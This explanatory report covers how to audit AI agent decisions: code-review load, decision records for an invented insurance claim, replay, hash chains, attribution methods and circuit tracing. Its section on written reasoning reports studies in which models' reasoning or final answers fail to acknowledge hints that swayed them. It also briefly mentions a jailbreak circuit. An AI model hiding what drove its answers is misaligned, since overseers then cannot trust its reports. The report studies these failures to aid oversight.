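When AI produces work faster, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company took until the tenth month to reach that target. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

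The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. By then AI tools also wrote most of the code, so their errors may overlap with those of the AI reviewers.

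He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the study did not measure defects that nobody had noticed. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

Results vary more across public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though people may have read some of them without recording a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it.

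AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

Reviewers also miss errors. Pan and colleagues cite a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, with references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation. They also list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the human causes of failure.

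Suppose an adjuster in the invented example charges $10 to review a claim and catches 80% of the agent's errors. Reviewing every claim would leave an error rate of 0.6% and bring the total cost to $12.60 per claim, compared with $12.20 without any review. If the insurer instead sends adjusters only the 20% of claims with the lowest confidence, which contain 13 of every 15 errors, the total falls to $5.88 per claim.

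Now suppose cheaper runs lead the insurer to handle twice as many claims with the same adjusters. Each review takes half as long and costs $5, but the adjusters catch only half of the errors in the claims they review. The total cost rises to $8.00 per claim. Even if the runs became free, each claim would cost $7.80, nearly $2 more than before the insurer expanded.

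## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

Some wrong decisions will get past all of the insurer's checks, and the insurer can then find out what happened only from what it saved at the time. A decision record is the stored information about one decision: the inputs, the version of the system, the steps it took, its output and what people did. Much of this information changes or disappears within months, so the insurer has to choose what to save before it knows which decisions customers will dispute.

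### The record of one refused claim

In this invented case, a customer claims £3,200 on 12 March after a burst pipe floods the kitchen, and attaches a plumber's handwritten note reading "house empty 3 wks". The policy excludes burst pipes in a home that has stood empty for more than 30 days. The agent misreads the 3 as an 8, concludes that the house was empty for eight weeks, and denies the claim. The insurer requires an adjuster to confirm every denial, and one does so after nine seconds. The customer complains in June.

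The table lists what the insurer should have saved and what it could not find out without each item.

| Field | Contents for the invented claim | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The claim form and the scan of the note, unaltered | Did the customer's evidence support the claim? |
| Retrieved documents | The full policy wording and the search that found it | Which rule did the agent apply, and was it in force? |
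| Model version | The provider's dated version, not just the product name | Which system made the decision? |
| Prompt version | The complete instructions and tool descriptions | Did the insurer's own instructions contribute to the error? |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and length limits | Could a random draw have decided the claim? |
| Tool requests and responses | Each database query with its result, and the order to send a letter | Did the agent get wrong information, or misuse correct information? |
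| Output | The full text, the stated confidence and the final action | Did the software interpret the model's text correctly? |
| Human review | The adjuster's name, the screen displayed, the action taken and the reason | Could the adjuster have noticed the error? |
| Time | When each step began and ended | Did the review happen before the letter went out? |

The record should contain the documents themselves or point to permanent copies. A link to "the current policy wording" will lead to the wrong text once the insurer revises the wording. Permanent copies take little space because thousands of claims share the same wording and prompt. The insurer can store each version once and put its hash in each claim's record. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash.

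An insurer can easily overlook settings that it leaves at the provider's defaults. The software should log their actual values, because the provider may change a default.

Many systems record only that a person approved a decision. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes that the database keep the scores from before and after a human review, and reject any intervention that lacks a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, and a rationale. In the invented case, the insurer would need such an entry even though the adjuster changed nothing. But a log cannot show whether a review was substantive or a formality, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. It can provide hints, such as the adjuster's review time of nine seconds, or a screen that showed the agent's summary without the plumber's note.

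### Observations and interpretations

The scan of the plumber's note is an observation, and "The house was empty for eight weeks" is the agent's interpretation of it. If the insurer had kept only the agent's summary, the denial would look correct, because eight weeks is more than 30 days. Finding the error requires comparing the summary with the scan.

Agents produce many interpretations of this kind, such as summaries of long documents and notes that they use in later steps. Jarmak describes a design in which one program adds every observation to a source record that nothing can overwrite, and another writes summaries to a separate store. Each summary includes its origin and the version of the program that extracted it, so a better program can later rebuild all the summaries from the source. If the system replaced the source with the summary, nobody could recover what the summary left out.

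A model's explanation of its own decision is an interpretation, and it may not match how the model reached the decision. Solozobov therefore wants an explanation to count as evidence only when it has independent support, such as an entry from a conventional program that performed the check.

### Replaying the decision

Playing back the model's stored responses tests only the software around the model, for instance whether it correctly turned the model's text into a denial. To test the model itself, the insurer has to call it again:

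1. It restores the recorded versions of the model, the prompt, the tool descriptions and the surrounding software, and checks their hashes where it holds the files.
2. It gives the model the exact input from March, including the retrieved documents, without running the search again.
3. It answers the model's tool requests with the recorded responses. The real tools stay disconnected, so the replay cannot send a second letter or pick up data that changed after March.
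4. If a request differs from the recorded one, the software notes the point and stops, because the record contains no response to it. Continuing would require a copy of the insurer's databases as they stood in March.
5. The insurer compares the result with the record, using a standard that it set in advance.

Because rounding and batching can change the output even when every recorded item matches, the standard has to allow for small numerical differences. Suppose a model originally gave an insurance claim a fraud score of 0.7312 and gives it 0.7309 on replay. With a tolerance of 0.001, the two scores count as the same. Scores of 0.7503 and 0.7498 would also count as the same, but they lead to different actions if the insurer investigates every claim that scores 0.75 or more. The comparison therefore has to cover the decision as well as the score.

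A language model's output needs a different test, because one changed token can alter all the text that follows. If the insurer has the model's weights, it can feed the recorded output back through the model and check the scores at each token. Small differences do not accumulate, because the model works from the recorded text instead of its own new output. At temperature zero, every recorded token should have the highest score or be nearly tied for it. Rounding is unlikely to explain a token that scores far below the top. Such a token suggests that the record names the wrong model, prompt or settings, or that someone has changed the text.

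If the agent samples at random, a single rerun provides little information. Suppose the insurer runs the invented claim 20 times with different seeds and the agent denies it 17 times. The 95% Wilson interval for the chance of a denial runs from 64% to 95%, so the March denial was typical of this agent.

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, the insurer can no longer run claims on it, because the insurer never had the weights. It can still replay the stored responses. Running the claim on a successor model shows how the insurer would treat it today, which may help the customer, but is not evidence of how the old model behaved. Even 97% agreement between the two models on old test claims doesn't help much, since a disputed claim may well be among the 3% on which they differ.

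The insurer can prepare for a model's withdrawal by running each denied claim several more times while the model is available. If the invented agent denies 1,000 claims a month, ten extra runs per claim at $0.20 each would cost $2,000 and double the monthly bill for model runs. Waiting until the provider announces the withdrawal and then rerunning only the disputed claims is cheaper, but it misses any complaint that arrives later. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem if the insurer also keeps the software and a compatible GPU.

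### Why replay does not show that a decision was proper

A replay that reproduces the invented denial shows only that the result is repeatable. Solozobov observes that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the right data was available, whether the model was suitable for the task, or whether a person should have stepped in.

Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for decision records, the Decision Event Schema, which sorts the information in each record into six property groups. The table shows how these groups apply to the invented denial.

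| Property group | What replay needs | What a judgement of the denial also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context: what went in | The scan and the retrieved wording | Whether better evidence was available, such as electricity readings |
| Decision logic: how the system processed it | The model, prompt and settings | Why the insurer thought the model could read handwriting |
| Decision boundary: which systems took part | The recorded tool responses | Which system supplied each item, and who was responsible for it |
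| Quality indicators: how confident the system was | Nothing | The agent's confidence, and the level at which it should have referred the claim |
| Human override record: whether a person intervened | Nothing | What the adjuster saw, and whether they had the time and authority to overrule the agent |
| Temporal metadata: when it happened | The order of the steps | Exact times, and proof that nobody changed the record later |

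Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, which goes through because only scores of 0.75 or more trigger a review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, a replay will reproduce the score and the approval. To judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment, an investigator would also need a record of the threshold and the reasons for it.

Even a record with all six groups filled in shows only what the system received, not what it should have received. If the policy database was out of date in March, the record will contain the outdated policy, and finding the error requires comparing the record with the original source. Solozobov adds that some errors never prompt anyone to investigate. A fraudulent payment that the system wrongly approved leaves the same kind of record as a genuine one, and no customer will complain about it. The insurer's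 random checks for drift would find some of these errors.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

After the complaint in June, someone at the invented insurer might be tempted to lengthen the adjuster's nine seconds or add a reason for the denial. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)

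h₃ = H(record 3, h₂)

Changing record 1 changes h₁, and therefore every later hash. But an insurer that controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes within minutes. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the insurer's control, such as an auditor, already holds a copy of a later hash. Sharing one hash a day is enough to protect everything the insurer logged before that hash was shared.

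Checking a chain means going through every record after the disputed one. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is faster to check. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To show that one record belongs to the tree, the insurer needs to supply only one other hash from each level. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents built on this principle. Its measured proofs were 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which corresponds to 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. The customer's representative could check the invented denial this way without seeing any other customer's claim.

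Zhang says the system's guarantees do not cover attackers with full control of the computer, because they could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. An older design for secure logs has a similar limit. Solozobov explains that an intruder cannot change entries written before the takeover undetected, but can still delete entries or add false ones afterwards.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If an insurance adjuster signs an approval, the insurer cannot later attribute it to someone else, unless another person had access to the adjuster's private key.

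An insurer can use a commitment to keep its rules secret and still prove later that it did not change them. It computes a hash of the rules together with a long random number and publishes only the hash, from which outsiders cannot work out the rules. If a dispute arises, the insurer gives the rules and the random number to a court or regulator, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

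*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) recommends commitments as one of several tools for making automated decisions accountable. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the rules is not enough, because people may still doubt that those rules decided their own case, and full disclosure could help tax cheats avoid an audit. Their aim is "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision maker announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. They acknowledge that this does not make the rules good. The invented insurer could prove that it used the same prompt and policy wording for every customer in March, and the denial would still be wrong. It also could not commit to the weights of a hosted model, because only the provider has them.

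None of these methods shows that a record was true when the system wrote it or that the log is complete. If the agent wrongly records that the house was empty for eight weeks, the hash and the signature will protect that statement as securely as a true one. Numbering the entries reveals a later deletion, but not an event that the software never logged. The insurer can look for missing records by comparing the log with independent evidence. If the post room sent 1,204 denial letters in March and the log contains 1,198 denials, the insurer needs to account for the other six letters.

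### Decisions spread over several agents

Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did. This is harder when a decision involves many steps across several organisations. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a contractor's agent to assess the photographs of the kitchen, and the contractor's agent uses a model from a third company. Each organisation has its own log, clock and rules about how long to keep data.

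Solozobov identifies three problems in such systems. There may be no single moment of decision, because the result comes from many smaller decisions. The evidence may be scattered over logs that share no identifier, and some of it, such as the contents of an agent's working memory, may disappear when the task ends. Responsibility may also be unclear if one agent assigned work to another and could not see how it was done.

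The insurer can link the scattered evidence by giving each claim an identifier that is included in every request, including those to outside companies. For each task that one agent passes to another, Solozobov proposes recording the task, its limits, what the second agent was authorized to do, and which part of the result it produced. The proposal does not require the model's private reasoning. The insurer cannot force an outside company to provide these records, so it would have to negotiate for them in the contract.

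Logs also have to record an attempt separately from its effect. Jarmak describes a case where a system sends an instruction, the outside action takes place, and the system fails before saving the result. If the invented agent's log has only the entry "letter sent", nobody can tell whether the agent requested a letter or the post room sent one. Separate entries for the request, the effect and the saved result would show where the process stopped.

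Even a single organisation may keep such records in separate systems. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all four of the model, the rules, the connections between systems and the human oversight. Because this comparison supports Solozobov's own schema, an independent survey would be stronger evidence.

Solozobov also rated how many of the schema's six groups different kinds of system fill in without extra logging. The ratings are five for rule-based programs, three for systems that combine rules with a trained model, one for trained models with human review, and zero for systems of several cooperating agents. They are one author's judgements, not measurements. The zero does not apply to simpler agents with fixed tools, like the insurer's. Extra logging can recover some of what is missing.

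### Tests of whether records are sufficient

Few researchers have tested how well decision records work. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) evaluated a prototype that considers several ways of carrying out a request, discards any that break a policy, ranks the rest and selects one. The prototype saves a "decision artifact" with the candidates, the reasons for each rejection and the ranking. The test used published policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on many computers, and compared the artifact with a standard Kubernetes admission log, which records whether one proposed configuration passed the checks.

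Of the six questions Chernov wrote, an auditor could answer all six from the decision artifact but only two from the admission log: whether the system accepted the request and why it rejected a proposal. Two of the six concern alternatives, which an admission check never considers, so the difference in scores partly reflects the different purposes of the two systems.

The sixth question was whether an auditor could derive the decision again from the record, which was possible for all ten decisions in the test. The check selects the highest-ranked candidate that passed the policies and compares it with the recorded choice. It relies on the recorded policy results, so it would succeed even if the system had applied a policy wrongly. The prototype's records also lack some contents that Chernov's own definition requires, including a snapshot of the conditions at the time. An auditor could still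 answer all six questions, which suggests that the test was too easy to reveal such gaps.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) tests a recording framework called TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot. In one example, the robot stopped because its software detected a pedestrian 1.5 metres away. The record links this detection to the laser scan it was based on, and includes the distance, two metres or more, at which the robot would have slowed down instead.

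Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions were reconstructable, but also that 23 records were incomplete, which would make the figure 95.4%. The 98.1% is the average of the percentages for five scenarios with 100 decisions each. Temel defines a decision as either reconstructable or not, so each percentage should be a whole number, yet one is 96.6%. The published score may therefore include partial credit for incomplete records.

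Both percentages depend mainly on how Temel set up the simulation. Temel programmed it to cut the rationale short in 2% of decisions and to fail to generate the "what if" conditions in 2.5%, which together would spoil about 22 of 500 records. The definition requires only that the log contain the action, the alternatives and the rationale. No investigator tried to reconstruct an incident from the logs, and the scores for competing methods are Temel's estimates of what those methods could do.

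Temel attributes five missing records in the simulation to delays in writing the log under heavy load. In a real system, such gaps would occur at the busiest times, when failures may also be more common. The invented insurer can prevent them by holding each letter until the system has saved the record, but a robot that must act immediately to avoid hitting someone cannot delay its action in this way.

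### How long to keep records, and how to erase them

Storage limits what fast systems can keep. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of records a day. A fleet of 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 million gigabytes in six months, before compression. Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions. Investigators might then have only summaries of an incident discovered a week later.

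Solozobov proposes a similar compromise, in which every decision gets a minimal record, those that cross a threshold get more context, and those with high stakes get a full record. The hypothetical insurer does not need to compromise, because its 10,000 claims a month, at 5 megabytes each, take up 50 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

Privacy is a bigger constraint for the insurer. Its records contain bank details, medical reports and notes about which houses are empty. The longer it keeps them, and the more people have access, the more harm a leak can do. Yet the AI Act requires operators of some systems to keep logs for a minimum period, and customers may complain long after a decision. Data protection law also lets people ask for their data to be erased in some circumstances, which conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can change.

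One solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. The insurer stores the claim in an ordinary database and puts only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the claim without breaking the chain. The insurer must hash the claim together with a secret random number, because anyone can test guesses against a plain hash. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, so a computer can try them all almost instantly. When the insurer deletes the claim, it must delete the random number too.

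*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a protocol that adds zero-knowledge proofs to commitments. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. The protocol is meant to let the public check that secret records comply with secret rules, to prevent anyone from back-dating a record, and to make deletions accountable.

Whichever method the insurer uses, it cannot reconstruct a decision after erasing the evidence. The remaining hash shows only that a record once existed. If the insurer deleted the plumber's note in May, the only evidence left for a customer's complaint in June would be the agent's statement that the house was empty for eight weeks. The insurer should keep the original evidence at least until the time for complaints has passed. To calculate failure rates, it can keep less sensitive details for longer, such as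 the type of claim, the model version and whether the decision proved wrong.

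## From a record of events to the reasons for a decision

A complete record of the refused claim in the invented example shows that the agent read three weeks as eight and then denied the claim. It does not show that the misreading caused the denial, because the agent might have denied the claim anyway, for instance by treating the burst pipe as gradual wear. To find the cause, the insurer has to work out what the agent would have decided if something had been different. Methods for doing this differ in what they change and what they hold fixed, so they can give different reasons for the same decision.

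An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. A plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful, and faithfulness does not mean that the decision was good.

### Rules that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. The insurer could, for example, choose which water-damage claims to investigate by adding up points: 4 if the house stood empty for more than 30 days, 2 if the policy is less than three months old, and 1 if the claim exceeds £3,000. It investigates any claim with 5 points or more. The disputed claim, for £3,200 on an old policy, gets 5 points if the house was empty for eight weeks and 1 point if it was empty for three. The length of the absence therefore determines whether the insurer investigates this claim, and that explanation is faithful because adding up the points is the whole procedure.

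The sum can still mislead a reader who trusts its inputs. The agent misread the note, and the rule then used the resulting "more than 30 days" as a fact. The points also don't show why an empty house should count for so much.

A scoring rule suits decisions with a few fixed inputs. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2026), in *VADAOrchestra*, apply readable rules to investigations whose course depends on what turns up. A language model chooses which queries to run and writes logical rules to combine the results. A conventional program executes the rules, and the system adds every query and rule to a trace. In one example, the system checks whether a bank has lent more than 25% of its capital to a single borrower:

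1. Queries find loans to two companies, equal to 14.375% and 16.375% of the bank's capital. A rule compares each with the limit, and both pass.
2. Further queries find that one investment fund controls both companies.
3. A rule adds up the loans by controller and gets 30.75%. Another rule reports that this exceeds the limit.

An auditor can rerun the trace on the same data without the language model and get the same results, so the trace is a faithful account of the calculation, though a less complete one of the investigation. The language model looked into the owners because the two companies' profiles seemed similar. If it had missed the similarity, the trace would have ended after the first step, and the bank would have been wrongly cleared even though every line was correct.

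The system checks only the form of the rules before running them, so it can run a well-formed rule that has the wrong meaning. Baldazzi and colleagues found such errors when the smaller of their two language models, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the rules. With this model, VADAOrchestra's answers exactly matched the reference answers on 50% of 278 questions about bank data, compared with 58% for an ordinary agent with the same query tools. With GPT-4o, the figures were 65% and 63%.

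A rule in the published trace shows how easy such errors are to overlook. It lists what each controller's companies owe but leaves out the companies' names. The rules belong to the Datalog family of languages, and standard Datalog keeps only one copy of identical facts. Unless the program handles duplicates specially, two of a controller's companies that owed the same amount would count as one.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

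Feature attribution is meant for models that people cannot interpret directly. For a single case, it scores how much each input contributed to the model's output. Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* describes how LIME, a popular attribution method, could explain a prediction that a patient has flu. It might flag "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

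Another common method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint gain among players. It averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a trained model estimates the probability that a claim needs investigation from two facts:

| | Older policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| House empty for 30 days or less | 10% | 20% |
| House empty for longer | 30% | 80% |

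For an invented claim with a long absence and a new policy, the model returns 80%, which is 70 points more than for a claim with neither. The long absence adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10% to 30%) and 60 if it comes second (from 20% to 80%). The new policy adds 10 or 50. The Shapley values are therefore

long absence: (20 + 60)/2 = 40 points

new policy: (10 + 50)/2 = 30 points.

The shares add up to 70, as they should. But correcting the absence alone would lower the estimate by 60 points, so a customer would be wrong to read the first share as the effect of that correction.

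The result also depends on the baseline, the case with which the method compares the claim. The calculation above used a claim with a short absence and an older policy as the baseline. If the insurer instead compares the claim with others on long-empty houses, the baseline is 30%, and the method attributes nothing to the absence and all 50 points to the new policy. The main reason changes, although the claim and the model are the same. An insurer that wanted to play down a factor could choose a baseline that already includes it.

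Methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. LIME makes many altered versions of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the four combinations in the table count equally, the fitted weights are 40 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. The more heavily LIME counts versions close to the actual claim, the closer the fitted weights get to 60 and 50. Either setting is defensible, so the insurer should state which one it used.

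An attribution for a language model can rank the sentences in its input by their influence on the output. Evaluators test the ranking by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the model's support for its original output falls. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a new method beat the standard way of using five existing attribution methods in all 40 such comparisons, by 11% on average. The standard rankings had therefore missed some of what influenced the model. These tests also have a weakness, because deleting a sentence can leave a text unlike anything the model would normally receive.

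### Changing one thing and running again

The insurer can test a suspected cause more directly by changing it and running the agent again, which is called a counterfactual rerun. In the invented case, the agent denied the claim in 17 of 20 reruns (85%) with the original scan. When the insurer replaced the scan with a typed note that said "house empty 3 weeks", the agent denied the claim in 2 of 20 reruns (10%). A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 46 to 87 percentage points, so the replacement very probably caused the drop.

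However, the typed note changed both the handwriting and, in effect, the number that the agent read. A third version, with a typed note that says "8 weeks", separates the two effects. If the agent denies the claim in 19 of 20 runs with this version, then typing alone does not lead to approval, and the decision depends on the number.

Comparing one run of each version would have given much weaker evidence. If the agent denied the claim half the time with either note, a single pair of runs would still show a denial followed by an approval a quarter of the time.

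Even four reruns can be too few. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) tests whether a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, influenced a model's answer by removing it and asking the question four more times. When the model originally gave the suggested answer, the paper counts the suggestion as influential if the model repeats that answer at most once in the reruns, and as not influential if it repeats it three or four times. It discards cases with two repeats. Suppose a model gives a certain answer half the time whether or not anyone suggests it. When its original answer matches the suggestion, this rule has a 31% chance of wrongly labelling the suggestion influential.

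Counterfactual reruns can also miss a cause when there are two sufficient ones. If the customer's policy had also lapsed, neither correcting the note alone nor renewing the policy alone would change the denial, so each factor would seem irrelevant. The insurer would have to change both at once, and with 20 possible factors there are 190 pairs to try.

### Which step of an agent made the difference

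Temel points out that LIME and the Shapley-based method SHAP explain single outputs, not a sequence of decisions. An agent's early step can affect the result directly, or indirectly by changing later steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how to separate these effects and how easily the calculation can go wrong.

Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third steps do not affect the outcome. The second, a retrieval, produces either value with equal probability. The fourth, the execution, copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved and executed values. In the run that Mahale analyses, both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

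To measure a step's effect, the software lets that step choose again and calculates how far the average outcome moves. The answer depends on what the later steps do in the meantime:

| Step | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse their original random numbers | Later steps repeat their original actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
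| Third (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps draw new random numbers, the first step appears as important as the retrieval, because rerunning from the first step also reruns the retrieval, which changes the outcome. Reusing the original random numbers removes this error. The retrieval then produces 1 again unless something that affects it has changed, and the two steps without influence get an importance of exactly zero.

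The last column measures the direct effect. With the execution fixed at 1, a new choice of the retrieved value lowers the average outcome by 0.25. The remaining 0.25 of the retrieval's total effect of 0.50 comes from its influence on the execution.

A total effect of zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the execution reverses the retrieved value. The two values then average 0.5 whatever the retrieval produces, so the retrieval has no total effect even though it directly affects the outcome.

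A step that always makes the same choice also gets a zero. If the invented insurer's agent read the plumber's 3 as an 8 every time, rerunning the reading step would change nothing, and the cause of the denial would appear harmless. To see the effect of the misreading, the insurer would have to substitute the correct reading, as in the substitution experiments at the start of this report. Mahale therefore advises interpreting every zero together with how often the step's action changed.

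Two reasonable methods can also identify different steps as the cause. Mahale compared picking the step with the largest effect in the middle column with an earlier rule, which picks the last step whose effect is clearly not zero. Over 60 simulated runs, the earlier rule always picked the execution, while the largest effect was at the retrieval in 52. The earlier rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the largest effect shows which step's own action made the difference. An insurer should say which of these it means by "the cause".

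These calculations place strict requirements on the record. The system must derive each random number from the run and the step alone, so that an altered run can reuse the same numbers. Its computation must be batch-invariant, or rounding differences may be mistaken for an effect of the alteration. A fixed rule rather than another model must also determine the outcome.

Reusing random numbers also works poorly once the model's input has changed, because the same number may select a different token. In simulations where the original and new token probabilities differed by 18%, reusing the number selected the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending mainly on vocabulary size. Maximal coupling raised this to 82% in every case, but it requires the token probabilities from the original run. An insurer that uses a hosted model can get these only if its provider supplies them.

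Mahale's paper is a draft by a single author. It tests the methods only on artificial chains, not on a language model. The experiment that would show whether ordinary logs identify the steps that matter has not been run.

### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many language models write out their reasoning, which is the easiest explanation to obtain. Researchers test its faithfulness by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. They select the cases in which the model switches to that answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

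The AI company Anthropic ran a well-known version of this experiment in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These rates are low, yet both models were trained to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found such models significantly better at mentioning these cues than other models.

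Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints, which all pointed to wrong answers, changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged hints from stolen answers 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged claims that they had previously given the hinted answer only 35.5% of the time.

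The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, found one in 97.3%. The search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

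Young also ran each version of a question only once, through a commercial service, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. In those cases, a model could not be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

Users often see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning text does. In Young's keyword counts, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, and an answer that only names an option would not mention the hint.

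Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by telling models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". They tested 11 leading models with suggestions from users and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. Guessing scores 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 named it in 55%, but also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini these rates were 71% and 65%, so its statements contained almost no information about whether a suggestion had influenced the answer.

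Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues used their removal test to find which suggestions had mattered, then trained four smaller models to report the result. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, still got about one statement in six wrong across several kinds of information. Training the same model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answer. Training on user suggestions alone made statements about other kinds of information worse.

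A model's written reasoning is therefore useful as a lead. In the invented case, the insurer can follow up "the house was empty for eight weeks" by comparing the agent's reading with the scan, and a reason the insurer has forbidden would justify an immediate inquiry. The text cannot prove that the stated reason was decisive, let alone that an unmentioned one played no part. If an agent gave less weight to notes from tradespeople with foreign names, its reasoning might never mention a name. The insurer could test for that by changing the plumber's name and running the claim many times.

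The insurer can also change "eight weeks" to "three weeks" in the recorded reasoning and let the model continue from there. If denials become much rarer, the decision depends on that statement. Young cites earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the written reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

### Inside the network

Circuit tracing examines the model's computation instead of its text. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how they influence one another and the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how the software replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute and runs one prompt through the modified network. It then draws a graph linking the input to the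 output through the active features. The strength of each link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its influence on the next.

For the invented denial, such a graph might show a feature for long absences raising the score for "deny". But the graph would describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the replacement treats the computation as linear and freezes attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The graph therefore cannot explain why the model concentrated on one sentence of the policy.

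People also have to work out what each feature means. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human interpretation, such as reading texts that activate a feature. Their software groups features and describes them automatically. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. In a small Llama model, it also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) aimed at obtaining harmful advice.

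The shape of the graph may be informative even without labels. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined models that answer from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deep, well-connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had fragmented ones. An insurer could use such a pattern to choose which decisions to review, but not to explain a decision to a customer.

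Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the attribution graphs they used for circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The method also requires the model's weights, so the insurer could not use it on a hosted model.

### Whether anyone needs the reasons

All these methods are imperfect, and some philosophers doubt that explanations are necessary. Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody understands how it works inside. People trust thermometers on a similar basis. The evidence for reliability comes from technical checks such as validation, the expertise and scientific knowledge behind the system, and critical debate among those who use its results.

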